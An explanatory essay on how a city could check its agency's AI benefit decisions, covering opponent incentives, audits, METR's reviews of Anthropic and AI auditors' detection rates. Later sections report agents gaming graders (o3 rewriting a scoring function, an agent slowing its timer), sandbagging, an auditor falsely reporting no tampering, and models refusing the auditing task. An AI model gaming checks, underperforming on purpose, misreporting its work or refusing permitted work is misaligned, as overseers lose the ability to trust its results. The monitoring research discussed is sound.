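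Some people regard the existence of several frontier companies as a safeguard in itself. Their best argument is that a flaw stays hidden only if every company keeps quiet. If each of five companies independently had a 20 percent chance of exposing a flaw, there would be a 67 percent chance that at least one did (1 − 0.8⁵), compared with 36 percent for two companies. A newcomer with no government customers has little to lose from a scandal. Others object that these chances aren't independent, because the same fear of losing government work keeps all the established companies quiet at once.

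Which view is right probably depends on the flaw. If the provider's model misreads payslips and a rival's doesn't, the rival has a strong reason to say so, and the council can verify the claim. If every company's model misreads them, or if the job would be better done without AI, the companies share an interest in keeping quiet, and adding more of them may not help. Rivals are therefore much more useful for checking an agency's claim that it bought the best available system than its claim that its decisions were right or that no better way existed.

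Unlike the council, a claimants' association can't influence the rival by offering it the next contract. If the association's members complain of $40,000 in missing payments, no AI company will risk its relations with 40 cities to prove them right.

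## Paying for opponents: advocates, auditors and bounties

If no AI company will take the claimants' side, somebody has to pay an opponent that will. A bounty looks like the cheapest way, since the city pays only for errors that the opponent proves. But an opponent that checks hundreds of sound decisions earns nothing for that work, so a bounty works poorly for checking an agency that is usually right.

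### The checker's dilemma

Suppose it costs the claimants' association $100 to check one benefit decision, and the city pays $5,000 for each error the association proves. If p is the chance that a decision is wrong, a check earns $5,000 × p on average, so checking pays only when

p > 100 / 5,000 = 2%.

If the agency gets 99 percent of its decisions right, the association earns $50 for every $100 it spends on checking, so it stops. The agency eventually notices that nobody is checking and saves money by letting its AI skim the files. Once errors pass 2 percent, checking becomes profitable again, the association resumes it, and the agency takes more care. Nothing in this cycle keeps the error rate far below 2 percent for long, and at that rate 200 of every 10,000 decisions are wrong.

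Raising the bounty to $20,000 lowers the threshold to 0.5 percent, or 50 decisions. No bounty can bring it to zero, because checkers would earn nothing from an agency that made no errors. If the opponent's AI recognises only half of the errors in the files it reads, the threshold doubles from 2 to 4 percent, so a weak opponent stops checking the agency sooner than a strong one does.

Recruiting more opponents can weaken each one's incentive to check. If ten associations all check every file and split the bounty, each gets $500 per error, and checking is profitable only when more than 20 percent of decisions are wrong. Each association may also skip the work in the hope that another is doing it.

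### Retainers, planted errors and bonds

Blockchain designers face this problem because some of their systems depend on a single honest challenger. Because a main blockchain is slow and expensive, an optimistic rollup processes transactions elsewhere and then posts the results to it. The results stand unless somebody challenges them within a set period. *Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that this is secure only if at least one checker is honest and diligent, which means downloading the data and rerunning the transactions even when nothing ever seems to go wrong. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) models the dilemma formally and concludes that the participants' incentives don't match the behaviour these systems need.

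According to *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022), rewards for finding errors aren't enough to keep checkers working. The system has to reward checking, or punish inaction, whether or not there are errors to find. The simplest way is a retainer, with the city paying the association $100 for each file it checks. The city could limit the bill by having only a random sample checked. At that price, the sample of 181 files needed to distinguish a 5 percent error rate from a 1 percent one would cost $18,100.

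An association on retainer is paid even if it approves every file without reading it. Truebit, a system for checking computations done outside a blockchain, addresses this problem by making participants occasionally post false results, so that checkers who look will regularly find errors. Arbitrum, a rollup, introduced challenges that checkers must answer to avoid a penalty. *Looking for Attention* proposes similar challenges at random times, with fines for wrong or late answers.

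The city could combine these ideas by slipping one invented wrong decision into every 100 files it sends to the association and deducting $15,000 for each one the association misses. An association that reads nothing then collects $100 per file but loses an average of $150 in deductions. An honest association that misses a fifth of the planted errors loses $30 per file in deductions, so the city should raise the retainer to $130 per file, which still leaves an association that reads nothing losing money. The test also measures how good the association's AI is. But the council can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, so if no councillor knows about back payments, the test won't show whether the AI can spot them.

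Rollups also have to discourage pointless challenges, because settling one on the main blockchain is expensive. Usually, the party that posts a result and the party that challenges it each put down a deposit, and the loser forfeits theirs. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023) studies checkers who put down deposits and also earn explicit rewards, whereas a closely related proposal relies on punishment alone. Users withdrawing their money have to wait until the challenge period ends. A city could borrow that rule too, and keep paying each claimant until the time for objections has passed.

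The more often councillors uphold baseless objections, the larger the bond the city needs. Suppose an AI can write a baseless objection for $1, the city pays $5,000 for each objection upheld, and councillors wrongly uphold 1 percent of baseless ones. A baseless objection then earns about $50 on average, and anybody could make money by objecting to everything. A bond of $50, lost if the objection fails, removes the profit. If the councillors wrongly upheld 20 percent, the bond would have to be about $1,250, which few people on benefits could afford. The city could require a bond only from those who object in bulk, and not from a claimant who contests her own case.

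Bonds don't solve the checker's dilemma, since an agency that makes few errors forfeits few deposits. They also don't stop the two sides from making a deal. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* notes that an attacker could bribe the operators of the main blockchain to block challenges. In the city, a provider that stood to lose a $1 million contract could easily offer the association more than $5,000 to drop an objection. Having several opponents helps, because the provider would have to pay off all of them.

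### Two advocates or one investigator

The council could hire one neutral investigator to look at both sides instead of paying an opponent. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why two partisans may give the council more evidence for its money. They assume that the council can't see how hard anyone searched and can base pay only on its final decision.

Suppose the council is deciding whether to loosen the agency's fraud filter, tighten it or leave it alone. Evidence that the filter stops valid payments is a reason to loosen it, and evidence that it lets fraud through is a reason to tighten it. If the council has both kinds of evidence, or neither, it leaves the filter alone. Searching for either kind costs $1,000 and has a 30 percent chance of success.

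The council can't pay the neutral investigator for leaving the filter alone, because she could earn that by doing nothing. It therefore promises her a bonus if it changes the filter. If she searches for one kind of evidence, she has a 30 percent chance of the bonus. If she searches for both, her chance rises only to

2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%,

because finding both kinds is as bad for her as finding neither. The extra search adds 12 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $1,000 / 0.12, or about $8,333, to make it worthwhile. The council then pays $3,500 on average for $2,000 of work. If each search had at least a 50 percent chance of success, no bonus would be big enough. An investigator who did find both kinds of evidence would also have a reason to hide one of them.

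Now suppose the council hires two advocates, one who gets a prize if the council loosens the filter and one who gets a prize if the council tightens it. Each has a 21 percent chance of winning, which requires her own search to succeed and the other's to fail. A prize of about $4,762 therefore covers the cost of a search on average, and the council pays an average of $2,000 in total. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that also depend on the information provided, and again finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

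Pay can keep a weak advocate working, but it doesn't make her better at finding evidence. If the claimants' advocate had only a 10 percent chance of success because she couldn't see the files, a prize of about $14,286 would still be enough to make her search. But the council would hear her side's evidence a third as often as before, and would keep a bad filter much more often.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, is more encouraging for the side that knows less. He compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties works better, even if the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because an arbitrator who hears both can choose which one has to prove its case.

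Suppose half of all disputed benefit decisions are right. When a decision is right, the agency can prove it 90 percent of the time, but when a decision is wrong, the claimant can prove it only 30 percent of the time, because the agency has most of the records.

| Who decides, and how | Share of disputes decided wrongly |
|---|---|
| A councillor who rules for the claimant unless the agency has proof | 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% |
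| A councillor who rules for the agency unless the claimant has proof | 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% |
| A neutral investigator who finds the truth 60% of the time and otherwise guesses | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% |

If the agency bears the burden of proof, the claimant can win without any evidence of her own, so she doesn't need an AI as good as the agency's. But the council has to know which side is better informed. If both sides could prove their case 60 percent of the time, the council would decide 20 percent of disputes wrongly whichever side bore the burden, and do no better than the investigator. The rule is also hard on an agency that made a correct decision but lost the payslip.

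*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1997), the working paper behind Shin's article, adds that each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the last, which isn't true of the arbitrator's information. This suggests that a city with a small budget might gain more by informing one side very well than by informing both slightly better.

### Auditors whom the polluter no longer chose

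The best evidence on who should hire a checker comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required certain factories to be audited yearly. The factories picked the auditors and paid them, often less than the measurements cost to take.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Other factories reported paying about 24,000. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

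Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules cut such reports by 80 percent. The factories then reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones made most of the reductions.

The auditors reported more honestly because of changes in their independence and pay, not their ability or access. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more honestly when the factory wasn't their customer. The rules called for three visits a year to every factory in both groups, but under the old system auditors apparently often skipped some of the measurements. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. A factory can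 undo a fair fee with a side payment if nobody repeats the readings, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

This design would suit a city quite well. The city could pay for checkers from a pool, assign them to departments by lot, and have a different checker recheck a fifth of the files. If all the checkers used the same AI, though, the second check would mostly catch laziness and dishonesty and could miss a blind spot they shared.

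### Public defenders and whistleblowers

Philadelphia ran something close to an experiment on how much an opponent's support matters. Since April 1993 the city has assigned every fifth murder defendant who can't afford a lawyer to its public defenders, and the other four to court-appointed private lawyers. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, used this rotation to compare outcomes in cases from 1994 to 2005. Compared with the appointed lawyers, the public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19 percent, the chance of a life sentence by 62 percent and the expected time in prison by 24 percent. They made no difference to the total number of charges on which defendants were found guilty.

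Both groups of lawyers faced the same courts. The public defenders had two experienced lawyers on each case, with investigators and other specialists as needed. All of them drew salaries, and they could hire an expert witness from their own funds. An appointed lawyer had to ask a judge to approve the money. After interviewing judges and lawyers, Anderson and Heaton also point to the appointed lawyers' conflicts of interest and relative isolation. The advantage therefore seems to have come from a mixture of strength and independence. (Anderson had worked in a different unit of the public defenders' organisation.)

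The study doesn't show that the verdicts became more accurate. Some of the defendants who avoided a murder conviction may have been guilty, and better-supported lawyers win more often for guilty clients too. This gives a city reason to measure an opponent by how many real errors it finds rather than how many disputes it wins.

Unlike outside lawyers and auditors, the agency's own staff already see the files. An employee who comes across an error at work hasn't spent $100 looking for it, so the checker's dilemma hardly applies. Bounties may therefore work much better for insiders than for outside opponents. In the city, a caseworker who notices the AI counting back payments as monthly income can report it without an AI of her own, but she needs a reward, or at least protection, that makes up for the risk to her job.

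### What a reviewer saw in the private report

AI companies have begun to let paid and unpaid outsiders examine them. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and kept a fuller version private. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the private version for METR, which also investigated the incident at OpenAI. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", which here means a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend.

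Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with a much better AI could not have found those examples in the public version. The reviewers found them because they had access to the private report. That access was fairly narrow, since they relied on the private report alone and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers' conclusions stayed the same after Anthropic had read it.

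METR had wider access for its next review, in November, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's public report had described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two but said that more than two was plausible, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

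METR published this verdict in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Still, citizens who want to judge the dispute have to take METR's word for it because they can't check the redacted evidence, and in the code and logic experiment critics helped only when judges verified their objections.

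A city could avoid some of this by letting a few councillors or a court see the evidence in private and judge it on the public's behalf, much as judges already do with trade secrets.

### Opponents who depend on the people they oppose

Some critics think outside reviewers of this kind are too close to the company. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from the audit.

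METR's terms have improved since the summer. In September METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which it had done unpaid and with ten working days of access. Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. These changes make it harder for Anthropic to hide a bad result, but they don't fully answer SE Gyges, since Anthropic granted the access voluntarily.

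Money creates a more familiar kind of dependence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Yet Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Accenture is already the biggest user of Anthropic's programming tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

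The Gujarat experiment supports Anthropic's view of how the funding should work, and gives some reason to doubt its interim arrangement. Accenture may well do the work honestly, but auditors under Gujarat's old system filed false reports despite formal safeguards, including the threat of losing their licences for doing so.

Public funding can also give a council influence over its opponent. If the council pays the claimants' association from its yearly budget, it can cut the payment after an embarrassing finding. That would be harder if the city fixed the funding for several years when it bought the AI. On the $1 million contract from the earlier example, a 2 percent levy would raise $20,000 a year, enough to pay for checking the 181 files. The association would still have to worry about its funding under the next contract, and the council could still choose an opponent that was unlikely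 to criticize it.

### An opponent with a smaller budget

A levy of this size would still leave the association with less money than the agency. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) identifies unequal funding as the main weakness of adversarial systems. In its model, opposing parties always achieve a given level of justice at a lower social cost than a state investigator. But what each party can spend depends mostly on its wealth, which can lead to large inequalities, so a state investigator may still be the better choice.

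How much a smaller budget matters depends on what the opponent is looking for. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that weighs the most favourable evidence from each side with an ideal investigator who averages a sample. It finds that neither is always better, because the opposing parties know more but the investigator is neutral.

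The first few files that an opponent reads correct a councillor's estimate far more than the last few. Suppose the quality of the agency's decisions ranges evenly from 0 to 100. The agency reads 99 files and shows the council its best decision, which will score about 99. The association can afford to read only nine files and shows the worst decision among them, which will score about 10. A councillor who averages the two scores gets 54.5, close to the true average of 50, although the association read less than a tenth as many files as the agency. If the association could afford to read only one file, she would get 74.5 on average.

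That works because bad decisions are common in this example. But the back-payment error affects only one case in 200, so nine files drawn at random have about a 96 percent chance of containing none. More money would help by letting the association read more files. But if its AI doesn't recognise a back payment, it will miss the error however many files the association can afford to check.

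## Checking with weaker AI when no strong independent one is available

Whether the claimants' association can spot a back payment depends partly on which AI models it can get. In late 2026 it can rent a public frontier model on the provider's terms, or run an open-weight model, which is usually a few months behind. It can't get the stronger models that companies keep for internal use, such as the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

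### What the association can get

An association that relied on one rented model could lose access to it halfway through an appeal. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) were comparing six models as detectors of cheating by AI systems when Grok 4.1 Fast became unavailable on the public service they were using, and they had to leave it out of several comparisons.

Nobody can take back a model that the association has already downloaded. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days after closed models open-weight models reached the same scores. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, which Epoch AI compares to the gap in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

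The lag of open-weight models varies with the task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months in computer security as of October. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, knowingly or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle a benefits file it has never seen.

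These figures all measure the distance to the best public models, but the agency may not be using one. If it bought its AI a year ago and hasn't upgraded since, today's best open-weight model is probably better. The association would then have the stronger AI, at least until the agency upgrades.

The largest open-weight models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. The association would more likely pay a hosting company than run the model itself. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that once a developer publishes a model's weights, other organisations can host it. The association could therefore switch hosts if its current one cut it off.

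A large organization can host its own model cheaply. Revolut, a financial technology company, moved about 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming tools to its own copy of the open-weight model GLM 5.3. This cut its AI-assisted coding costs by roughly 90 percent, according to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*. But Revolut's staff first had to tune the system, which initially took 14 seconds to respond. An association without such staff could run a smaller model on an ordinary gaming computer, without having to send files outside its office. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models of that size catch up with a leading model within a year of its release.

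Open-weight models also seem to be about as good as many closed ones at locating a fault. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) had models pick out the cheating commands in 169 records of AI agents at work. The open-weight Kimi K3 scored between 50 and 53 out of 100, as did GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored only 65, so councillors can't count on any of these models to find the right page of a file.

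### How well AI auditors catch misbehaviour

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several models as auditors on transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks, which METR (2025) had released. Human reviewers had labelled some of the transcripts for misbehaviour, so Hall and Thompson could compare the models' verdicts with the reviewers'.

They looked for reward hacking and for sandbagging, where an agent deliberately performs below its ability. METR had found 103 natural examples of reward hacking. It had to create most of the sandbagging examples by telling Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, then having another model remove mentions of those instructions from Claude's written reasoning.

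Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests with GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano, and added three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 percent of the sandbagging, with the false-alarm rate held at 5 percent. OpenTools puts GPT-5's figure for reward hacking at 98 percent. The best results in METR's own tests a year earlier were 87 percent for reward hacking and 78 percent for sandbagging. METR had run GPT-5 with its private reasoning switched off, which may account for some of the difference.

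In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to build a system that solved programming problems. It noticed that it shared a software library with the grader, and rewrote the scoring function so that it would always pass. Every auditor caught this. But in an example from METR, an agent slowed the clock that timed its program, making the program seem to run a thousand times faster. The model o4-mini gave this transcript a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

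Two of the newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the auditing. Hall and Thompson suspect that different wording would have got them to do it, but they kept close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. An association could also find that the best model it can rent refuses to do the auditing.

Small auditors can be much worse than larger ones, but not on every kind of material. Quan and colleagues tested GPT-5 nano alongside more capable models on METR's transcripts and five other collections. The table shows how often each model flagged harmless records and how accurate it was on two kinds of material.

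| Model | Harmless records flagged | Accuracy on long agent transcripts | Accuracy on other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

GPT-5 nano scored far below the other models on the shorter material but matched them on long transcripts, because the others did much worse there. Quan and colleagues caution that the two kinds of material differ in many ways besides length. Still, an association shouldn't assume that a model's overall score shows how well it will handle a long case file.

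Small models have particular trouble telling cheating from honest failures. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) had an AI agent match orders to delivery records, a task similar to benefits work, and had other models look for cheating. With one set of instructions, a model with eight billion parameters caught 13 of 14 cheating attempts but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With another set, it flagged no honest failures but caught only four cheating attempts. The more capable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught nine attempts and flagged one honest failure. Fourteen attempts are too few for a precise comparison, but better instructions evidently didn't make up for the small model's limited ability.

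### One alarm in seven

Suppose the association's checker does as well on benefit decisions as the strongest auditors did on sandbagging. It flags 80 percent of wrong decisions and 5 percent of right ones. If 1 percent of the agency's 10,000 decisions are wrong, it flags

0.80 × 100 = 80 wrong decisions and

0.05 × 9,900 = 495 right ones.

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, about one in seven, are real. A checker that flagged correct decisions as often as GPT-5 nano flagged harmless records would raise nearly 3,500 false alarms.

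The ratio of false alarms to real catches improves when errors are more common. If 4 percent of the decisions were wrong, it would be three to two, the same ratio that OpenTools reports from Hall and Thompson's study. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) cites a real case in which METR found cheating in 18 of 789 runs by GPT-5. METR's AI judge missed 16.7 percent of the cheating and had a false-alarm rate of 4.6 percent. At those rates it would catch 15 of the 18 and raise about 35 false alarms, so three in ten alarms would be real.

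Even though only about one in seven flagged files contains an error, the checker saves a lot of reading. At ten minutes a file, councillors could read the 575 flagged files in about 96 hours and find 80 errors. To find that many by reading files at random, they would have to read about 8,000. But the other 20 errors are scattered among the 9,425 files that the checker passed, and finding them all would mean reading almost everything. The association could set the checker to flag files more readily, but it would then flag more right decisions too. Hall and Thompson conclude that today's auditors don't look feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

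An estimate is easier because nobody has to find the 20 missing errors to count them. Suppose councillors read 100 of the flagged files, drawn at random, and find 14 errors. That suggests about 80 errors among all 575. If the checker is known to catch 80 percent of errors, the total is about

80 / 0.8 = 100.

Chance could easily put this estimate anywhere between about 55 and 145. Without the AI, councillors would have to read about 1,600 randomly chosen files, instead of 100, to get an equally narrow range.

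The estimate is too low if the checker cannot detect a whole type of error. Suppose 50 of the 100 wrong decisions involve back payments and the checker misses all of them. If it catches 40 of the other 50, the estimate comes to 50 errors, half the true number, and nothing in the flagged files would show that the rest were missed.

A good estimate of the error rate also doesn't repay any claimant. Diakopoulos (2026) emphasises in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits only produce information, which others then have to act on. A council that learns its agency has a 1 percent error rate may well decide that this is good enough.

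### Making the agency prove its case

The association's AI can't show that most of the decisions it flags are wrong, but it may not have to. If the agency bears the burden of proof, as in the example based on Shin's work, the AI only has to raise a doubt. The flagged decision then stands only if the agency can prove from the file that it was right.

The more decisions the council asks the agency to prove, the more right ones it will reverse. Suppose again that the agency can prove 90 percent of its right decisions and none of its wrong ones. If the council demanded proof of all 10,000 decisions, it would reverse the 100 wrong ones and 990 right ones. If it demanded proof only of the 575 that the weak checker flagged, it would reverse 80 wrong ones and about 50 right ones. Using the weak checker therefore means that the council reverses about 940 fewer right decisions but leaves 20 wrong ones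 uncorrected.

The agency also has to prepare 575 proofs, which would take about 290 hours at half an hour each. An association with no limit on flags might flag every decision, and the council would again reverse 990 correct ones. A limit of 600 flags would prevent this and give the association a reason to flag the most doubtful cases first.

Putting the burden of proof on the agency gives it more work but doesn't make the councillor better at judging the evidence, so the agency can still seem to prove a wrong decision. For a back payment, it can produce a genuine payslip, the income limit and a correct calculation. A councillor who doesn't know that the money covers earlier months might accept this as proof.

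The council can help her by rejecting any argument that the agency can't break into parts she can check. But this works badly when the evidence consists of many small clues. Suppose the agency's AI links 40 applications to a fraud ring through slight coincidences in timing, wording and bank details, and is right about 38 of them. Each coincidence proves little by itself, and a councillor can't verify how much they prove together. Under this rule, the 38 fraudulent applicants keep their benefits along with the two innocent ones.

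Some cities may accept that cost, since it falls on the budget and not on a person who can't pay the rent. But the rule also limits how much the city can gain from a better AI. If the agency's AI starts reaching sound conclusions that it can't explain in checkable steps, the council will have to reject them. The agency might also respond to the rule by writing neat justifications that have little to do with how its AI reached the decision.

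### Getting more out of weak tools

These calculations all depend on knowing how good the checker is. Planted errors can measure that, as well as keep a paid checker honest. Apollo Research (2026) tests its checkers by inserting failures into real AI coding sessions. An association could similarly take 100 files that a tribunal has confirmed as right, put an error into a copy of each, and run the checker on the originals and the copies.

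If the checker flags 80 of the altered files, its true catch rate on such errors is probably between 71 and 87 percent. If it flags five of the originals, its false-alarm rate is probably between 2 and 11 percent. That second range is uncomfortably wide, because the checker could flag anywhere from about 200 to 1,100 correct decisions in the city. A council that trusted the 5 percent figure might reverse twice as many correct decisions as it expected. More confirmed files would narrow the range, if the association could get them.

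The measurements can also go out of date quickly. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well AI finds known errors in economics papers that evaluate public policies. The best models found about 30 percent of the errors 18 months ago, and one found 99 percent in July 2026. The cheapest way to catch half of the errors cost about 90 times less than a year before. But models missed more when a paper had several errors, and their stated confidence wasn't reliable enough to decide which papers a person could skip. The 99 percent also applies only to the types of error the researchers listed.

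Once the association understands an error well enough to plant it, it may not need AI to find similar ones. In Kezendirane's experiment, a program with two simple rules caught all 14 cheating attempts and flagged only one honest failure. The association could write a rule that flags any payment well above a claimant's usual wage. The rule would also flag some overtime and bonuses, but a councillor can dismiss those quickly.

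Rules can't catch a trick that nobody has thought of, and a more capable model may not help either. Kezendirane also tested a form of cheating that neither the rules nor the instructions mentioned, in which the agent completed extra orders to raise its completion rate. Gemini usually described this behaviour correctly but flagged none of the 30 cases. The small model flagged all 25 cases in the larger round of tests, but gave false reasons. In the city, a councillor who opened the file and couldn't find the fault the checker described would probably dismiss the alarm, even though the decision was wrong.

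The association can also combine two models from different developers. It must then choose whether to act when either model flags a decision or only when both do. The table shows results for independent errors and for errors with a correlation of 0.6, assuming that each model catches 80 percent of errors and flags 5 percent of correct decisions.

| Rule | Errors caught, out of 100 | Right decisions flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
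|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Either of two, independent | 96 | 965 | 9% |
| Either of two, correlated | 86 | 683 | 11% |
| Both, independent | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| Both, correlated | 74 | 307 | 19% |

If the two models' errors were independent, the agency could avoid most false alarms by acting only when both models flag a decision. Correlated errors remove much of this benefit because both models then tend to flag the same correct decisions.

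Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that groups of mostly open-weight models gave very good value for money. But a plain average of many models' scores treats every model as equally good, so the poor ones can make the result worse, as *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap* (2025) explains. Giving the better models more weight usually requires examples with known answers, which the planted errors could supply. The association should also be careful about having a cheap model choose what a better one reads. When Quan and colleagues had GPT-5 nano select excerpts for Qwen 3.5 Flash, Qwen was noticeably worse at telling cheating from honest work than when it chose its own.

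If the only capable model available is the one the agency uses, the association can still run it in a new conversation. That removes the model's bias towards its own output but not its blind spots. The model will also have only the information the association gives it, so if the agency based its decision on a letter the association doesn't have, the model may flag a correct decision as unsupported.

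### Errors that stay out of reach

Suppose a caseworker told a claimant by phone that she needn't report a payment, and nobody made a note of the call. Any AI that reads her file will conclude that she hid income. Demanding proof from the agency doesn't help her, because the agency can point to the file. She needs somebody to believe her account, or a rule requiring the agency to record its calls.

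Deliberately poor work, known as sandbagging, can also leave no trace in a single file. METR warns that skilled sandbagging might look just like a weaker model's work, so detecting it may require comparing results across many tasks. In METR's tests, auditors were clearly worse at detecting sandbagging when they couldn't see the agent's written reasoning. An association outside the agency would rarely see such reasoning, so the 80 percent figure is probably too optimistic for it.

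Other flaws are visible in the files, but the association's AI is too weak to find them unaided. It can find some of them once somebody knows where to look. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a security flaw that had been in the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years. *System Over Model, Tested* describes an attempt to find it again with two small open-weight models that run on a personal computer, searching about 50 files in the right part of the system. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a rerun found it among many false alarms. If a stronger AI exposed the back-payment error in another city, the association could probably find the same error in its own city with a weaker one.

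If the agency has to keep its files, the association can also recheck this year's decisions next year, when open-weight models may have caught up with today's best public models. For this to help a claimant whose appeal deadline has passed, the council would have to extend the deadline for errors that nobody could have found earlier, and she would still have gone a year without the money.
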